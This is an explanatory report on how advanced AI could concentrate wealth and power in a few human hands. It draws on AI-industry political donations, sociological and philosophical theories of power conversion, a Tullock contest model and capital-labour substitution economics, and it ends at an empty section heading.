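# AI, Concentrated Wealth and Power, and Societal Resilience

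## The question and the terms it uses

AI-enabled power concentration is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will put much of a society's wealth, and much of its capacity to get things done, in the hands of a small group of people. Economists have long studied how machines change the division of income between workers and owners, and political scientists how rich people get what they want from governments. AI connects these subjects because the same systems could earn money for their owners and do the persuading, analysing and policing that the rich and powerful now have to hire people to do.

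### A fortune and what it bought

Greg Brockman is the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In May 2026 he said in court that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). He and his wife Anna have also become major political donors. In September 2025 they each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC allied to Donald Trump, according to The Independent's *Trump-affiliated super PAC saw lots of first-time donors giving $1m*. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates directly. Based on the totals in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*, the couple supplied about a quarter of what the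 committee raised in the second half of 2025. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that another $25 million went in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry.

The gifts total $50 million, about one six-hundredth of the $30 billion stake. Shares in a private company are not cash, so the ratio probably makes the gifts look easier to afford than they were. Still, this small fraction of the stake is a great deal of money in politics.

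Leading the Future wants a single, light set of national AI rules in place of state laws, but its advertisements mostly talk about the economy and immigration. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) traces this method to the crypto industry's 2024 campaign. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts the group's spending on the 2026 elections at $54 million or more and reports that 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Many of those candidates ran in safe seats, so the results are poor evidence of the spending's effect.

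Its best-known target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* examined federal records showing that Think Big, a committee funded mostly by Leading the Future, spent more than $8 million against him. Bores lost even though Public First, a rival group that wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from the AI company Anthropic, spent $15 million supporting him. Some of Leading the Future's spending also failed. NDTV Profit reports that the group spent over $4.1 million backing a Republican Senate candidate who lost in South Carolina, and over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who ended up supporting state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

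The gift also hurt Brockman's standing among his own staff. OpenAI employees criticised it as an attempt to block regulation, and some pledged more than $200,000 to another pro-regulation super PAC. In June 2026 Brockman told staff he had no plans to give more, and the second $25 million that Leading the Future had announced never arrived, Stan reported.

This case is easy to over-read in either direction. A man who holds no elected office put $50 million into national politics at little cost to himself, and a group he helped to fund worked to end the congressional campaign of one of the industry's best-known regulators. Yet voters, his own employees and a competitor with money to spend all had the means to push back and used them. How would advanced AI affect that balance? If it put a larger share of wealth and of the ability to act in a few hands, it might also become easier to turn money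 into influence, and influence into status or control. That could change how well a society withstands shocks and corrects its mistakes.

### Power, influence, control and status

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. This adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that someone within a social relationship gets his way even though others resist. The broader definition is useful because it also covers power that isn't exercised over another person, such as a company's ability to build a power station to which nobody objects.

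That breadth covers two abilities that people often don't distinguish. Power to do things is the capacity to bring about a result, such as a new drug or a working bridge. Power over people is the capacity to make others act, or give way, as one wishes. Rose Hadshar makes a similar distinction between "the power to get stuff done" and political power in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. For most of history the two kinds of power have gone together, because large undertakings needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak and had to win or compel their cooperation. AI systems that do the work would weaken this link. Someone could then gain power to do things without others' consent, and later use it to gain power over people. Power to do things need not lead to power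 over people, however, since a drug company with superb AI chemists still needs a licence to sell the drug.

Influence is the ability to change what others decide while they can still refuse without losing more than they can bear. A donor has influence if a legislator takes his call and listens but can still vote the other way and lose only a donation, as Donalds in effect did. Control is the ability to determine an outcome even when those affected refuse or resist, as when the owner of most of a company's voting shares dismisses a board that wants to stay. The difference depends on how much people lose by refusing, which is a matter of degree. One donor among fifty has influence over a candidate. If the same donor supplies nearly all the money in a district where nobody wins without it, the candidate still has a formal right to refuse but little practical ability to use it.

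Status is a person's or group's rank in the esteem or deference of others. It is relative, so one person or group can rise only if another falls. If a president seats one company founder beside her at a state dinner, the other founders sit further away. Wealth, influence and status often go together, but not always. Brockman's gifts seem to have gained him some influence in Washington, or at least a chance of it, while lowering his status at OpenAI.

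### Concentration, resilience and the economic terms

Concentration is the share of a resource that its few largest holders have. For example, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI, according to Stead and Hobbs. The resource has to be specified, because a country may have very concentrated computing but very widely spread votes. Stead and Hobbs therefore divide power into political, economic, military, technological and epistemic kinds (the last meaning control over facts and knowledge), a list that overlaps with the sociologist Michael Mann's four sources of power. Concentration also differs from inequality, which describes the whole distribution. A billion poor people can get richer, and global inequality can fall, while the largest fortunes gain a larger share of all wealth.

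Societal resilience is a society's capacity to absorb a shock, keep essential functions running, and notice and correct its mistakes. A country shows resilience when shops can still sell food after a cyberattack takes down the payment system, and when an inquiry that the government cannot suppress later finds out what went wrong. Finding out what went wrong matters as much as keeping essential functions running, because a regime may survive a famine without ever learning that its own policy caused it.

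Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Few organisations can afford to build them. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that training Grok 4, a model Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost $480 million. Automation means using a machine for a task that a person used to do, as textile makers did when the spinning jenny replaced hand spinning. According to Hadshar, one such change, the printing press, helped shift power from the church to city merchants. AI might differ from earlier technologies by affecting many kinds of work at once.

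Capital is the stock of assets that bring their owners an income, such as buildings, machines, software and data centres. A shareholding like Brockman's is a claim on that income. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets. 80,000 Hours estimates that labour now receives around half of world output, or roughly $50 trillion a year. In an economy that produces 100 and splits it evenly between workers and owners, if AI takes over work that used to pay 20 and its owners receive all of that money, the labour share drops from 50% to 30% and the capital share rises to 70%. This example leaves out that total output would probably grow, that displaced workers might find other jobs, and that wages could rise for work only people can do.

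### How power is distributed now

Any claim that AI will concentrate power needs a baseline, and the evidence on how concentrated power and wealth are today is mixed. 80,000 Hours reports that over two billion people live in electoral democracies, while almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. This split depends a good deal on how one classifies India, which has more than 1.4 billion people. Over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and the three richest men together own about $1 trillion. As evidence against extreme concentration, Hadshar cites the fall in global income inequality and claims that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP and no country earns more than a quarter of it.

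The claim about companies holds comfortably. Hadshar divides Walmart's revenue, about $680 billion, by a world GDP of $110 trillion and gets 0.6%. Even this figure overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes what Walmart pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value each firm adds.

The claim about countries is slightly inaccurate. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) gives world GDP in 2025 as $118.35 trillion at market exchange rates, and FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) gives US GDP as $30.76 trillion. The US share was therefore 26.0%, which agrees with Gallup's rough figure. In the same two series, the US share was 24.0% in 2021 and has been above a quarter in every year since.

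Hadshar is right if output is measured at purchasing power parity, which economists often use to account for a dollar buying more in some places than in others. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $210.3 trillion on this measure, and the United States' share is about 15%. China has the largest economy. Statistics Times' *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026), which restates IMF projections, puts China's output $11.7 trillion above that of the United States in 2026, at roughly a fifth of the world total. Market exchange rates are a better guide to what a country can buy abroad, including advanced chips, while purchasing power parity is a better guide to what it can produce at home. No country comes near half of world output on either measure, so the broader point still holds: economic power is unequal today, but no single government or firm has most of it.

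### The argument in four premises

The second premise in the case for concern relies on the idea of conversion, which means using one kind of advantage to obtain another.

1. AI concentrates wealth and the ability to act in fewer hands.
2. AI makes it easier to convert wealth and the ability to act into influence, status and control.
3. The resulting distribution of power lasts, because it becomes hard to contest or reverse.
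4. That distribution weakens societal resilience.

Conclusion: concentrated wealth and power is a distinct long-run risk from advanced AI.

Each premise can fail separately. The first would fail if AI capabilities levelled off, or if competition kept good models cheap and widely available, and 80,000 Hours treats both as realistic possibilities. Hadshar also allows that human labour could become more valuable, at least for a time, if the tasks that only people can do became the bottleneck on growth. Even if the first premise failed, the second might hold, because cheap AI persuasion could let wealthy people gain more political influence with the money they already have.

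A society might also have trillionaires and still tax, regulate and outvote them, in which case the first premise holds but the second fails. The 2026 elections offer some support for this. Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on AI more than they feared pro-AI spending. According to the same article, however, a donor who cannot elect a majority may still have enough access to block a bill, because a federal law must pass both chambers and escape a veto.

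Without the third premise, the harm could be severe, but it would pass, as many monopolies and juntas have. Stead and Hobbs include this premise in their definition of extreme concentration, which requires that AI enable the acquisition of power, that most people lose theirs, and that nobody can meaningfully undo the result.

The fourth premise faces the most direct opposition, because concentration might make a society safer in some respects. A sole AI developer would have no competitive pressure to skimp on safety, and fewer people would have access to tools for making biological weapons. 80,000 Hours accepts both points and does not take a position on the net effect on other AI risks, but it argues that the race to become the sole developer could itself be dangerous.

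The conclusion needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who thinks the first premise is 70% likely, and each later one 70% likely if those before it are true, should think there is about a 24% chance that all four are true. These figures are illustrative, and 24% would be a high probability for a danger of this size.

Even if all four premises are true, the risk may not be distinct. The premises could describe ordinary inequality on a larger scale, or a world in which AI systems take power for themselves, and both of these risks already have names. 80,000 Hours limits its profile to power in human hands but admits that no clean line separates this from AI systems taking power, since many scenarios involve some of both.

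## How one kind of advantage turns into another

A billionaire who wants influence over a government, or a general who wants to be rich, usually has to spend time and money and use up other people's goodwill, and may still fail. AI could make it easier to turn wealth into power, or power into wealth, by reducing how much time, money and goodwill this takes, or by doing the work of people who might otherwise refuse to help. Sociologists have described why these conversions require so much, and philosophers have argued about which ones a society should prevent.

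### Mann's four sources of power

The sociologist Michael Mann (1986), in *The Sources of Social Power*, divides power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. Ideological power rests on shared beliefs and rituals, such as those of the medieval Church, and economic power on producing and exchanging what people need. Political power is the regulation of a territory from a centre, which only states do. Military power is "the social organization of concentrated lethal violence". Mann originally wrote "coercion" instead of "violence", but explained in a 2012 preface that an employer who threatens to dismiss a worker is coercing him without having military power. To get it, the employer would have to hire and arm soldiers, as the merchants of the British East India Company did. Their private army helped them become the rulers of much of India.

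Other scholars divide power differently. *Global Powers*, a book on Mann's work, adds nature and man-made objects to his list, making six sources. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, use five kinds and treat knowledge and narrative separately. The exact list matters less here than how readily one kind of power brings another.

*Four Power Networks Theory of Michael Mann*, a wiki summary from the P2P Foundation, compares power to energy because any of Mann's four kinds of power can turn into any other. Mann's own account suggests that this is harder than the comparison implies. He finds that each kind of power grows mostly out of its own past. To explain the modern state, he looks first at earlier politics, and to explain a new way of fighting, he looks first at the armies it was meant to beat. When one kind of power does contribute to another, only a specific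 feature of it tends to matter. Taxable wealth, for example, did more for the rise of states than general prosperity did. Grassland mattered to armies that fought with chariots or cavalry, and an iron industry mattered once it could make cannon. A country's total wealth was therefore a poor guide to how much military power it could get.

Sometimes no conversion is needed because the same people already hold both kinds of power. Mann's example is the Soviet state, whose officials ran the economy as well as the government. He also says that economic power probably isn't decisive in the end, contrary to what Friedrich Engels believed.

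### Bourdieu on the cost of conversion

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave economic resources a more fundamental role. In *Forms of Capital*, he uses "capital" more broadly than economists, who mean income-earning assets. Economic capital is money and property. Cultural capital is skill, knowledge and taste, along with related books, instruments and diplomas. Social capital is the help a person can call on through connections. Bourdieu argues that people can derive cultural and social capital from economic capital, but only with effort.

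Much of that effort is time. Money buys a car immediately, but a favour from an old friend depends on years of visits and gifts, made as if for their own sake. The delay is necessary, since a gift that the recipient repays on the spot is just a purchase. It also makes the investment risky, because the friend may be ungrateful and no contract obliges them to help. Bourdieu argues more generally that the better people disguise the economic side of an exchange, the more they risk losing what they put in. Education also takes time and carries risk. Rich parents can pay for a child's schooling, but the child has to do the studying and might fail, and nobody can sell a degree or leave it to an heir. A degree also loses value as more people get one.

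Bourdieu goes further and proposes a law like the conservation of energy, in which labour-time is the common measure and a gain in one area always requires a loss in another. This is hard to accept as more than a metaphor. He says that waste has no meaning in such a science, so a failed conversion would count as a loss like any other, and it is hard to see what evidence could refute the law. His examples give good support to the more modest claim that conversion takes somebody's time and that money can't always replace it.

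Bourdieu's example of a factory owner bears directly on AI. The owner needs only money to possess a machine, but he needs skill to use it, either his own or that of engineers he employs. Bourdieu expected that as machines came to embody more science, the people who could operate them would gain collective strength, unless owners could make them compete with one another. He also asked how anyone could concentrate skill without bringing skilled people together, "which can have all sorts of unwanted consequences". Engineers in one building can, for example, form a union or walk out together. An owner whose AI systems had the engineers' skills could concentrate those skills without gathering the people, and would avoid much of the trouble that Bourdieu thought unavoidable.

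### An official, a star and an oligarch

The deputy head of a national tax authority can order an audit that costs a company millions, yet she may earn much less than the company's finance director, and strangers don't recognise her. Mann's scheme fits her case well because it separates political power from wealth and fame. Her salary is fixed, and selling her decisions is a crime. She might still convert some of her position into money later by joining a firm that advises companies on tax, the kind of delayed and partly disguised exchange that Bourdieu describes.

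The same advantage can be much easier to turn into one thing than another. Taylor Swift became a billionaire mainly by selling songs and concert tickets to fans who pay willingly. Turning that appeal into political results is less reliable. She endorsed Kamala Harris for president in 2024, and Harris lost, though the endorsement may have won some votes.

Of the three cases, Mikhail Khodorkovsky's is the hardest to reconcile with Bourdieu's claim that economic capital is at the root of every other kind. In 2003 he was the richest man in Russia and ran the oil company Yukos. He funded opposition parties and complained directly to Vladimir Putin about official corruption. Security officers arrested him that October. Courts convicted him of fraud and tax evasion, and he spent ten years in prison. The state quickly destroyed much of his wealth by breaking up Yukos, whose main oilfields went to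 the state company Rosneft. His money had bought influence only while the people who commanded the police and the courts allowed it.

But the case also shows that states don't always prevail over the wealthy. In 1995, Khodorkovsky's bank acquired Yukos cheaply from a weak Russian government, in an auction that the bank helped to organise. Within eight years, he was losing the company on terrible terms. How easily one kind of advantage turns into another depends on institutions and on who controls them, so it can change much faster than the distribution of wealth.

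### Dominant goods and blocked exchanges

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a society should worry more about what else a good brings people than about how unequally they hold it. He distinguishes monopoly, in which one person or group holds nearly all of some good, from dominance, in which having one good brings many others with it. A family that owned every famous painting would have a monopoly, but the paintings might bring it few other goods. If everyone had the same amount of money, no one would have a monopoly on it, but money would still be dominant if it could buy court verdicts.

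Walzer doubts that equalising money would work. People would soon trade their way back to inequality, and a state strong enough to keep correcting this would attract anyone who wanted to monopolise political power. He prefers to attack dominance, where having one good is enough to get another. Each good belongs to a sphere with its own standard of distribution, so medical care should go to the sick and office to the qualified. Walzer calls the result complex equality. Many small inequalities would remain, he writes, but inequality would not be "multiplied through the conversion process" (quoted in Arneson 1990, *Against "Complex Equality"*).

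Walzer's practical tool is the blocked exchange, a sale that law or custom prevents, such as the sale of votes, jury verdicts or political offices. He also discusses the American Civil War, when a man drafted by the Union could pay $300 to avoid service. Congress abolished most of these payments in 1864, but a drafted man could still hire a substitute, so the richest could still buy their way out at a higher price. Blocking one kind of sale often leaves the richest with a more expensive alternative, and the block protects people only to the extent that the remaining alternatives are expensive.

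Arneson objects that complex equality may contain almost no equality. Even if every sphere followed its own standard perfectly, the same people could come first in all of them, by wide margins, because the traits that bring success in school might also bring high pay, good health and high office. Walzer anticipates this objection and replies that such a society would be inegalitarian, but would suggest that a society of equals had never been a realistic possibility. Arneson thinks this reply undermines Walzer's theory, because Walzer is judging the society by the ordinary idea of equality he had claimed to replace.

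Arneson's second objection is about domination. Walzer expects domination to end once goods stop crossing between spheres. But feudal custom approved of lords dominating serfs, and many modern societies accept that a boss has tight authority over employees. Both fit the standards of their own spheres. According to research by Andrew Walder that Arneson cites, party officials in Chinese state factories gave scarce consumer goods to politically loyal workers, and employees generally accepted this. If accepted meanings decide which conversions are wrong, it is hard to object to this one.

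The first objection succeeds against complex equality as a theory of equality, but it does less to undermine the distinction between monopoly and dominance. Two societies might have the same people at the top of every sphere for different reasons. In one, they win each position separately by being better at each thing, while in the other they win one position and use it to gain the rest. A surgeon who goes bankrupt in the first society keeps her hospital post and her seat on the council. In the second, she loses both along with her money, and anyone who takes her fortune gets them too. The second society gives newcomers fewer separate chances and makes one contest much more important than the others. This argument does not depend on Walzer's view that the social meaning of a good determines who should have it.

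The second objection is harder to answer, because a company with the only advanced AI system could treat its users badly without using its position to gain any other kind of advantage. Stopping advantages in one sphere from carrying over into others would not give those users another supplier.

Walzer hopes that ordinary people would block such conversions themselves, defending their own spheres without much help from the state. But Arneson points out that spheres overlap (health care is both a commodity and a need) and that people who dispute a boundary regularly ask the state to settle it. A state that settles these disputes has interests of its own. *The Wealth-Power Nexus*, by Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen, describes a tenth-century Byzantine emperor who forbade poor peasants to sell their land to nobles. He said he was protecting the poor, but the paper suggests he more likely wanted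 to stop aristocrats from acquiring enough land to challenge him.

### Is wealth already power over people?

Blocked exchanges keep money out of places such as courts and parliaments. They address what Bennett and colleagues call "wealth in the state", as distinct from "power in the economy", which the rich exercise over other people without going through a government. Libertarians find power in the economy only where there is force or fraud, and economists find it where a firm can influence prices. A more radical view holds that property is itself a kind of power, so people with unequal property have unequal power.

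In *Wealth, Power, and Equality*, the philosopher Adam Lovett (2025) defends a version of the radical view. He argues that money gives its owner power directly, without first being converted into something else, whether power over someone means the ability to affect what he does or how well his life goes. The rich can pay others to do what they want, and most people will do a good many things for pay. Lovett argues that Sweden can limit what money buys in politics, but a country that stopped the rich from paying people at all would in effect have expropriated them.

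The ability to make someone better off, for example by paying him, can be power over him. Lovett defends this claim against the objection that only the ability to make someone worse off is power. In Lovett's thought experiment, you have a rare disease that will kill you without regular treatment. A doctor develops a cure and offers it on condition that you become his servant. He hasn't made you ill, and if he withholds the cure you are no worse off than if he had never existed, but he plainly has power over you.

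The case is convincing, but refusing means death, which isn't true of most offers of pay. If Elon Musk offered you a day's work as a bodyguard (another of Lovett's examples) and you already had a decent job, you could say no and be no worse off than before. In this report's terms, Musk would have influence, while the doctor has something close to control. A critic can therefore agree with Lovett about the doctor and still deny that every difference in wealth involves the same troubling kind of power. Competition among employers strengthens this objection. Ten rich employers who all want the same worker may have less power over her than one employer would, even if the ten are much richer in total.

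Lovett says that a person can validly consent to another's power only if she has decent alternatives, and that someone has less power when using it would have serious consequences for him. A strong neighbour in a well-policed town, for example, has less power over others because the police would arrest him for pushing them around. These two points suggest that a payer's power depends on how easily he can afford the payment and how much the other person would lose by refusing. Because such power comes in degrees, this gives less support to Lovett's conclusion that only complete equality of wealth would solve the problem. But very rich people would still have considerable power over anyone who badly needs their money.

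Lovett's argument would still apply if AI meant that the rich needed to pay fewer people. They might give fewer people orders, but the argument concerns what they can do, and they would still be able to pay. Their offers might also become harder to refuse. Suppose a job pays 100 and the worker's next-best option pays 90, so refusing costs her 10. If automation cuts the next-best option to 20, refusing costs her 80. The employer could then cut the pay to 40, and she would still have a good reason to accept.

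Workers would also lose power. An owner who needs a thousand engineers has to keep most of them willing to work, which gives them some say over what he does. If he no longer needs them, they lose that say, even if he never makes them an offer. Both effects depend on people's alternatives. A public income that everyone could live on would make his offers easy to refuse, much as a second doctor with the same cure would end the first doctor's hold over his patient. But it would not restore the engineers' ability to halt the owner's work, and people would then depend on whoever controlled the public income.

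### A contest for influence

A small piece of mathematics shows how the size of a holding and the ease of converting it combine. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a formula in 1980 for contests in which rivals spend resources to win a prize, such as firms lobbying for a government licence. If contestant i spends xᵢ, the chance that i wins is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

The exponent r measures how strongly differences in spending affect the result. When r is 0, everyone has an equal chance of winning, whatever they spend. When r is 1, the contest works like a lottery in which each unit of money buys one ticket. When r is above 1, a lead in spending brings a more than proportional lead in the chance of winning.

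Suppose three people hold 40, 30 and 30 units and each spends everything. With r at 1, the first person wins 40% of the time. With r at 2, that rises to 1,600 / (1,600 + 900 + 900), or 47%. With r at 3, it is 64,000 / (64,000 + 27,000 + 27,000), or 54%. The largest holder has gone from probably losing to probably winning, though nobody's wealth has changed. The table gives the first person's chance of winning for this distribution and three others.

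| Units held | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal holdings | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 40, 30 and 30 | 33% | 40% | 47% | 54% |
| 60, 20 and 20 | 33% | 60% | 82% | 93% |
| 40 against a coalition with 60 | 50% | 40% | 31% | 23% |

These numbers are illustrative and aren't estimates of anything about AI. Real contestants choose how much to spend, and much else affects who wins. In the New York primary that Alex Bores lost, the AI-funded group that supported him outspent the one that attacked him. Convertibility also involves more than r captures. A tax that took half of what each contestant spent would leave the chances given by the formula unchanged, because it would shrink every holding by the same proportion. A cap of 30 units per person would instead reduce the first person's chance to a third at any value of r.

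The last row of the table shows what happens if the two smaller holders combine, giving them 60 units against the richest person's 40. The richest person's chance stays at 40% when r is 1, but falls from 47% to 31% when r is 2 and from 54% to 23% when r is 3. A high r helps whichever side is largest, so it hurts the richest person once the others unite. This assumes that the others can agree on how to share the prize and that they lose nothing by combining. If quarrels and mistrust wasted a third of their 60 units, the two sides would be even, and any more waste would put the richest person ahead again. AI could help scattered people to organise, or help a rich opponent to divide them.

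The winner of one contest can also use the gains to compete in the next. Bennett and colleagues describe a company that lobbies for an unfair advantage, uses it to gain market power, and then has more money for lobbying. If the prize in the three-person contest were money, the largest holder's expected share of the total would stay at 40% when r is 1 and grow at any higher value of r.

In *To Protect Democracy from Oligarchy We Must Fight Inequality, but also Hierarchy*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosophers Janosch Prinz, Enzo Rossi and Manon Westphal argue that even fairly small differences in wealth can turn into important differences in status in a hierarchical society, so a cap on wealth that left some inequality might not be enough. In the second row of the table, a modest lead similarly becomes a large one at high r.

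If the prize is something that others need protection from, such as control of a regulator, the harm depends on concentration and convertibility (r) together. No one has an advantage if holdings are equal or if r is 0. Starting from 40 units and an r of 1, raising the largest holding to 60 adds 20 percentage points to its owner's chance of winning, and raising r to 3 instead adds 14. Doing both adds 53 points, more than the 34 from adding the separate effects.

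## How AI could concentrate wealth

The richest person's chance of winning a contest for influence depends partly on how much richer he is than the others. AI could widen that gap by changing who gets paid for producing things. Most income in rich countries now goes to workers, and nearly everyone can work at some point in life, but a few people own most of the property. If machines did most of the work, most of the income would go to the machines' owners.

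### Why more capital has usually raised wages

In a workshop with ten carpenters and five saws, a sixth saw is very useful because a carpenter is waiting for it, but an eleventh would mostly sit unused. As saws become plentiful, their owners can charge less rent for each one. Carpenters get more done once each of them has a saw, so employers who compete for them offer higher wages. If the rent falls faster than the number of saws grows, the owners get a smaller share of the workshop's income. Economists then call capital and labour gross complements. They are gross substitutes if one can replace the other so well that accumulating it raises its share of income. A saw that could build a table by itself would need no carpenter, and the hundredth such saw might be nearly as useful as the first.

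Economists often describe both cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A[aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. The exponent ρ depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, through ρ = 1 − 1/σ. The elasticity measures how readily firms swap one input for the other. At an elasticity of 2, a 10% rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use about 20% more capital per worker. If each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output, then

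capital share / labour share = (a / (1 − a)) × (K / L)^ρ

More capital per worker raises capital's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1 (ρ is positive), and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1 (ρ is negative).

Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, so the ratio of capital's share to labor's is 1/2. Capital per worker (K/L), scaled to start at 1, then grows tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ratio falls to 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.05, so capital receives about 5% of income. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and the ratio rises to 1/2 × √10 ≈ 1.58, so capital receives about 61%. The table also shows how output, wages and the total income of capital owners change if technology and the number of workers stay the same.

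| Elasticity | Capital's share | Output | Wages | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | × 1.4 | × 2.0 | × 0.2 |
| 1 | 33% | × 2.2 | × 2.2 | × 2.2 |
| 2 | 61% | × 3.0 | × 1.7 | × 5.4 |

In the first row, the owners have ten times as much capital as before but earn a fifth as much from it in total, so accumulation by the rich can correct itself. In the last row, their income grows more than fivefold, and that correction is gone. Wages still rise by about 70%, so gross substitution doesn't by itself make workers poorer, but they fall behind the owners. Extra capital stops raising wages altogether only in the extreme case of perfect substitutes, where machines can replace workers at a fixed rate in everything.

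### Piketty, and what AI would change

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow through the generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or some other shock interrupts this. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that he was probably wrong about the past but right about the future. They argue that his theory needs an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, and that most evidence puts it lower. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense if labour is the scarce input.

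Piketty's main evidence that capital and labor are substitutes came from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was unusually low relative to output and its share of income dipped. If capital and labor were complements, that share should have risen. But governments regulated capital heavily in those years. The economist Matthew Rognlie also found that the pattern reverses after adjusting for depreciation and prices and excluding housing.

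AI could raise the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour by removing the need for labour throughout the supply chain. No industry has reached that point yet. Trammell told Patel in a June 2026 podcast that capital accounts for only about half the value of American computers and electronics once you count the labour that went into the parts and the machines. A factory with no workers still depends on the people who built its robots. If robots also built those robots and mined the metal for them, a shortage of workers would no longer limit how useful an additional robot was.

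### Who owns the capital

A higher capital share increases inequality because capital ownership is much more unequal than wages. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. Doubling it gives the average gap between two randomly chosen people as a share of the mean. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, so two random incomes differ on average by 84% of the mean. For wealth, they give 0.75. They first used 0.83, from an older report by the bank UBS that is no longer online, so the exact figure is uncertain.

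If all Americans held the same mix of assets and capital's share of income rose to 100%, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people hold different assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, and a modest house doesn't help anyone build robots or run data centres. AI is more likely to raise the earnings of companies. In 2023, the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of publicly traded stock and the bottom half owned 1%, a difference of about 2,700 times per household. From these figures, Trammell and Patel estimate a Gini coefficient of 0.9 for stock. Their calculation ignores inequality within each wealth group, so the true number should be higher.

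Ownership of private companies is even more unequal. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000. One explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in things like unpublished technology, which large investors can pay experts to assess but small savers can't. Some firms also do most of their growing before they list on a stock exchange, so the public doesn't share in the gains from that growth.

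Trammell has since played down this point. In the June podcast he said that private firms made up well under 20% of the market value of US companies, excluding the smallest ones, that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long, and that AI might make going public cheaper. He expects the long trend towards easier investing to continue. If he is right, ordinary savers could buy into AI's growth, though the 42% of Americans who held no stock in 2022 would first need money to invest.

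### Why the gap could keep growing

In the scenario Trammell and Patel describe, inequality might settle at a very high level if everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, but they expect both to differ. Rich people have historically saved a larger fraction, and large investors can spread the fixed cost of good advice over more money. Small differences in growth rates compound, so after 70 years, wealth that grows by 7% a year is nearly four times as large as the same sum growing at 5%. In the past, capital accumulation pushed returns down and wages up, which limited how unequal wealth could become. With full automation, the main limits would be taxes, bad luck and spending, including by heirs.

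AI could also stop poor countries from catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because their workers became much more productive once they had modern equipment. If equipment could run without workers, that advantage would disappear, and countries' relative incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital each started with. A few countries could attract investment with oil or minerals, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

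Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, is less sure about this. He told Patel that cheap AI might let poor countries skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did when mobile banking spread faster there than in Germany. This could help a great deal as long as local people still have work that AI makes more productive. Without such work, a country needs a share of the profits. Trammell suggested that poor countries start buying a share now, through sovereign wealth funds or by subsidising their citizens' investments.

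### How high could capital's share go?

Capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may make it easy to substitute machines for workers, but argues that labour's share falls to nothing only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital accumulates without end. Capital can accumulate without end only if its return always stays above what savers need to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting to spend their money.

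The earlier example shows how accumulation could stop. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and capital initially earns 12% a year before depreciation. Savers need 8%, of which 5% covers depreciation and 3% compensates them for waiting. The return falls as capital accumulates, reaching 8% when capital per worker has quadrupled. By then capital's share has risen from a third to a half, and it stays there unless technology improves.

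Albrecht adds that rapid progress makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, savers need a gross return of about 33% a year before they will buy more of it. This is less of an obstacle to investment than it looks, because a chip becomes obsolete when a newer one does the same work for less. The old chip's owner loses, but next year's savings buy more computing. The extra depreciation lasts only as long as progress does, and while progress continues, machine prices keep falling, so even a constant flow of savings buys an ever larger effective stock of machines.

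Albrecht's distinction is still important, because workers who kept 30% of income rather than nothing could still save, bargain and pay taxes. But a capital share of 70% would itself be a huge change, and the case for concern about concentrated wealth doesn't depend on capital taking the remaining 30%.

### Things people want from other people

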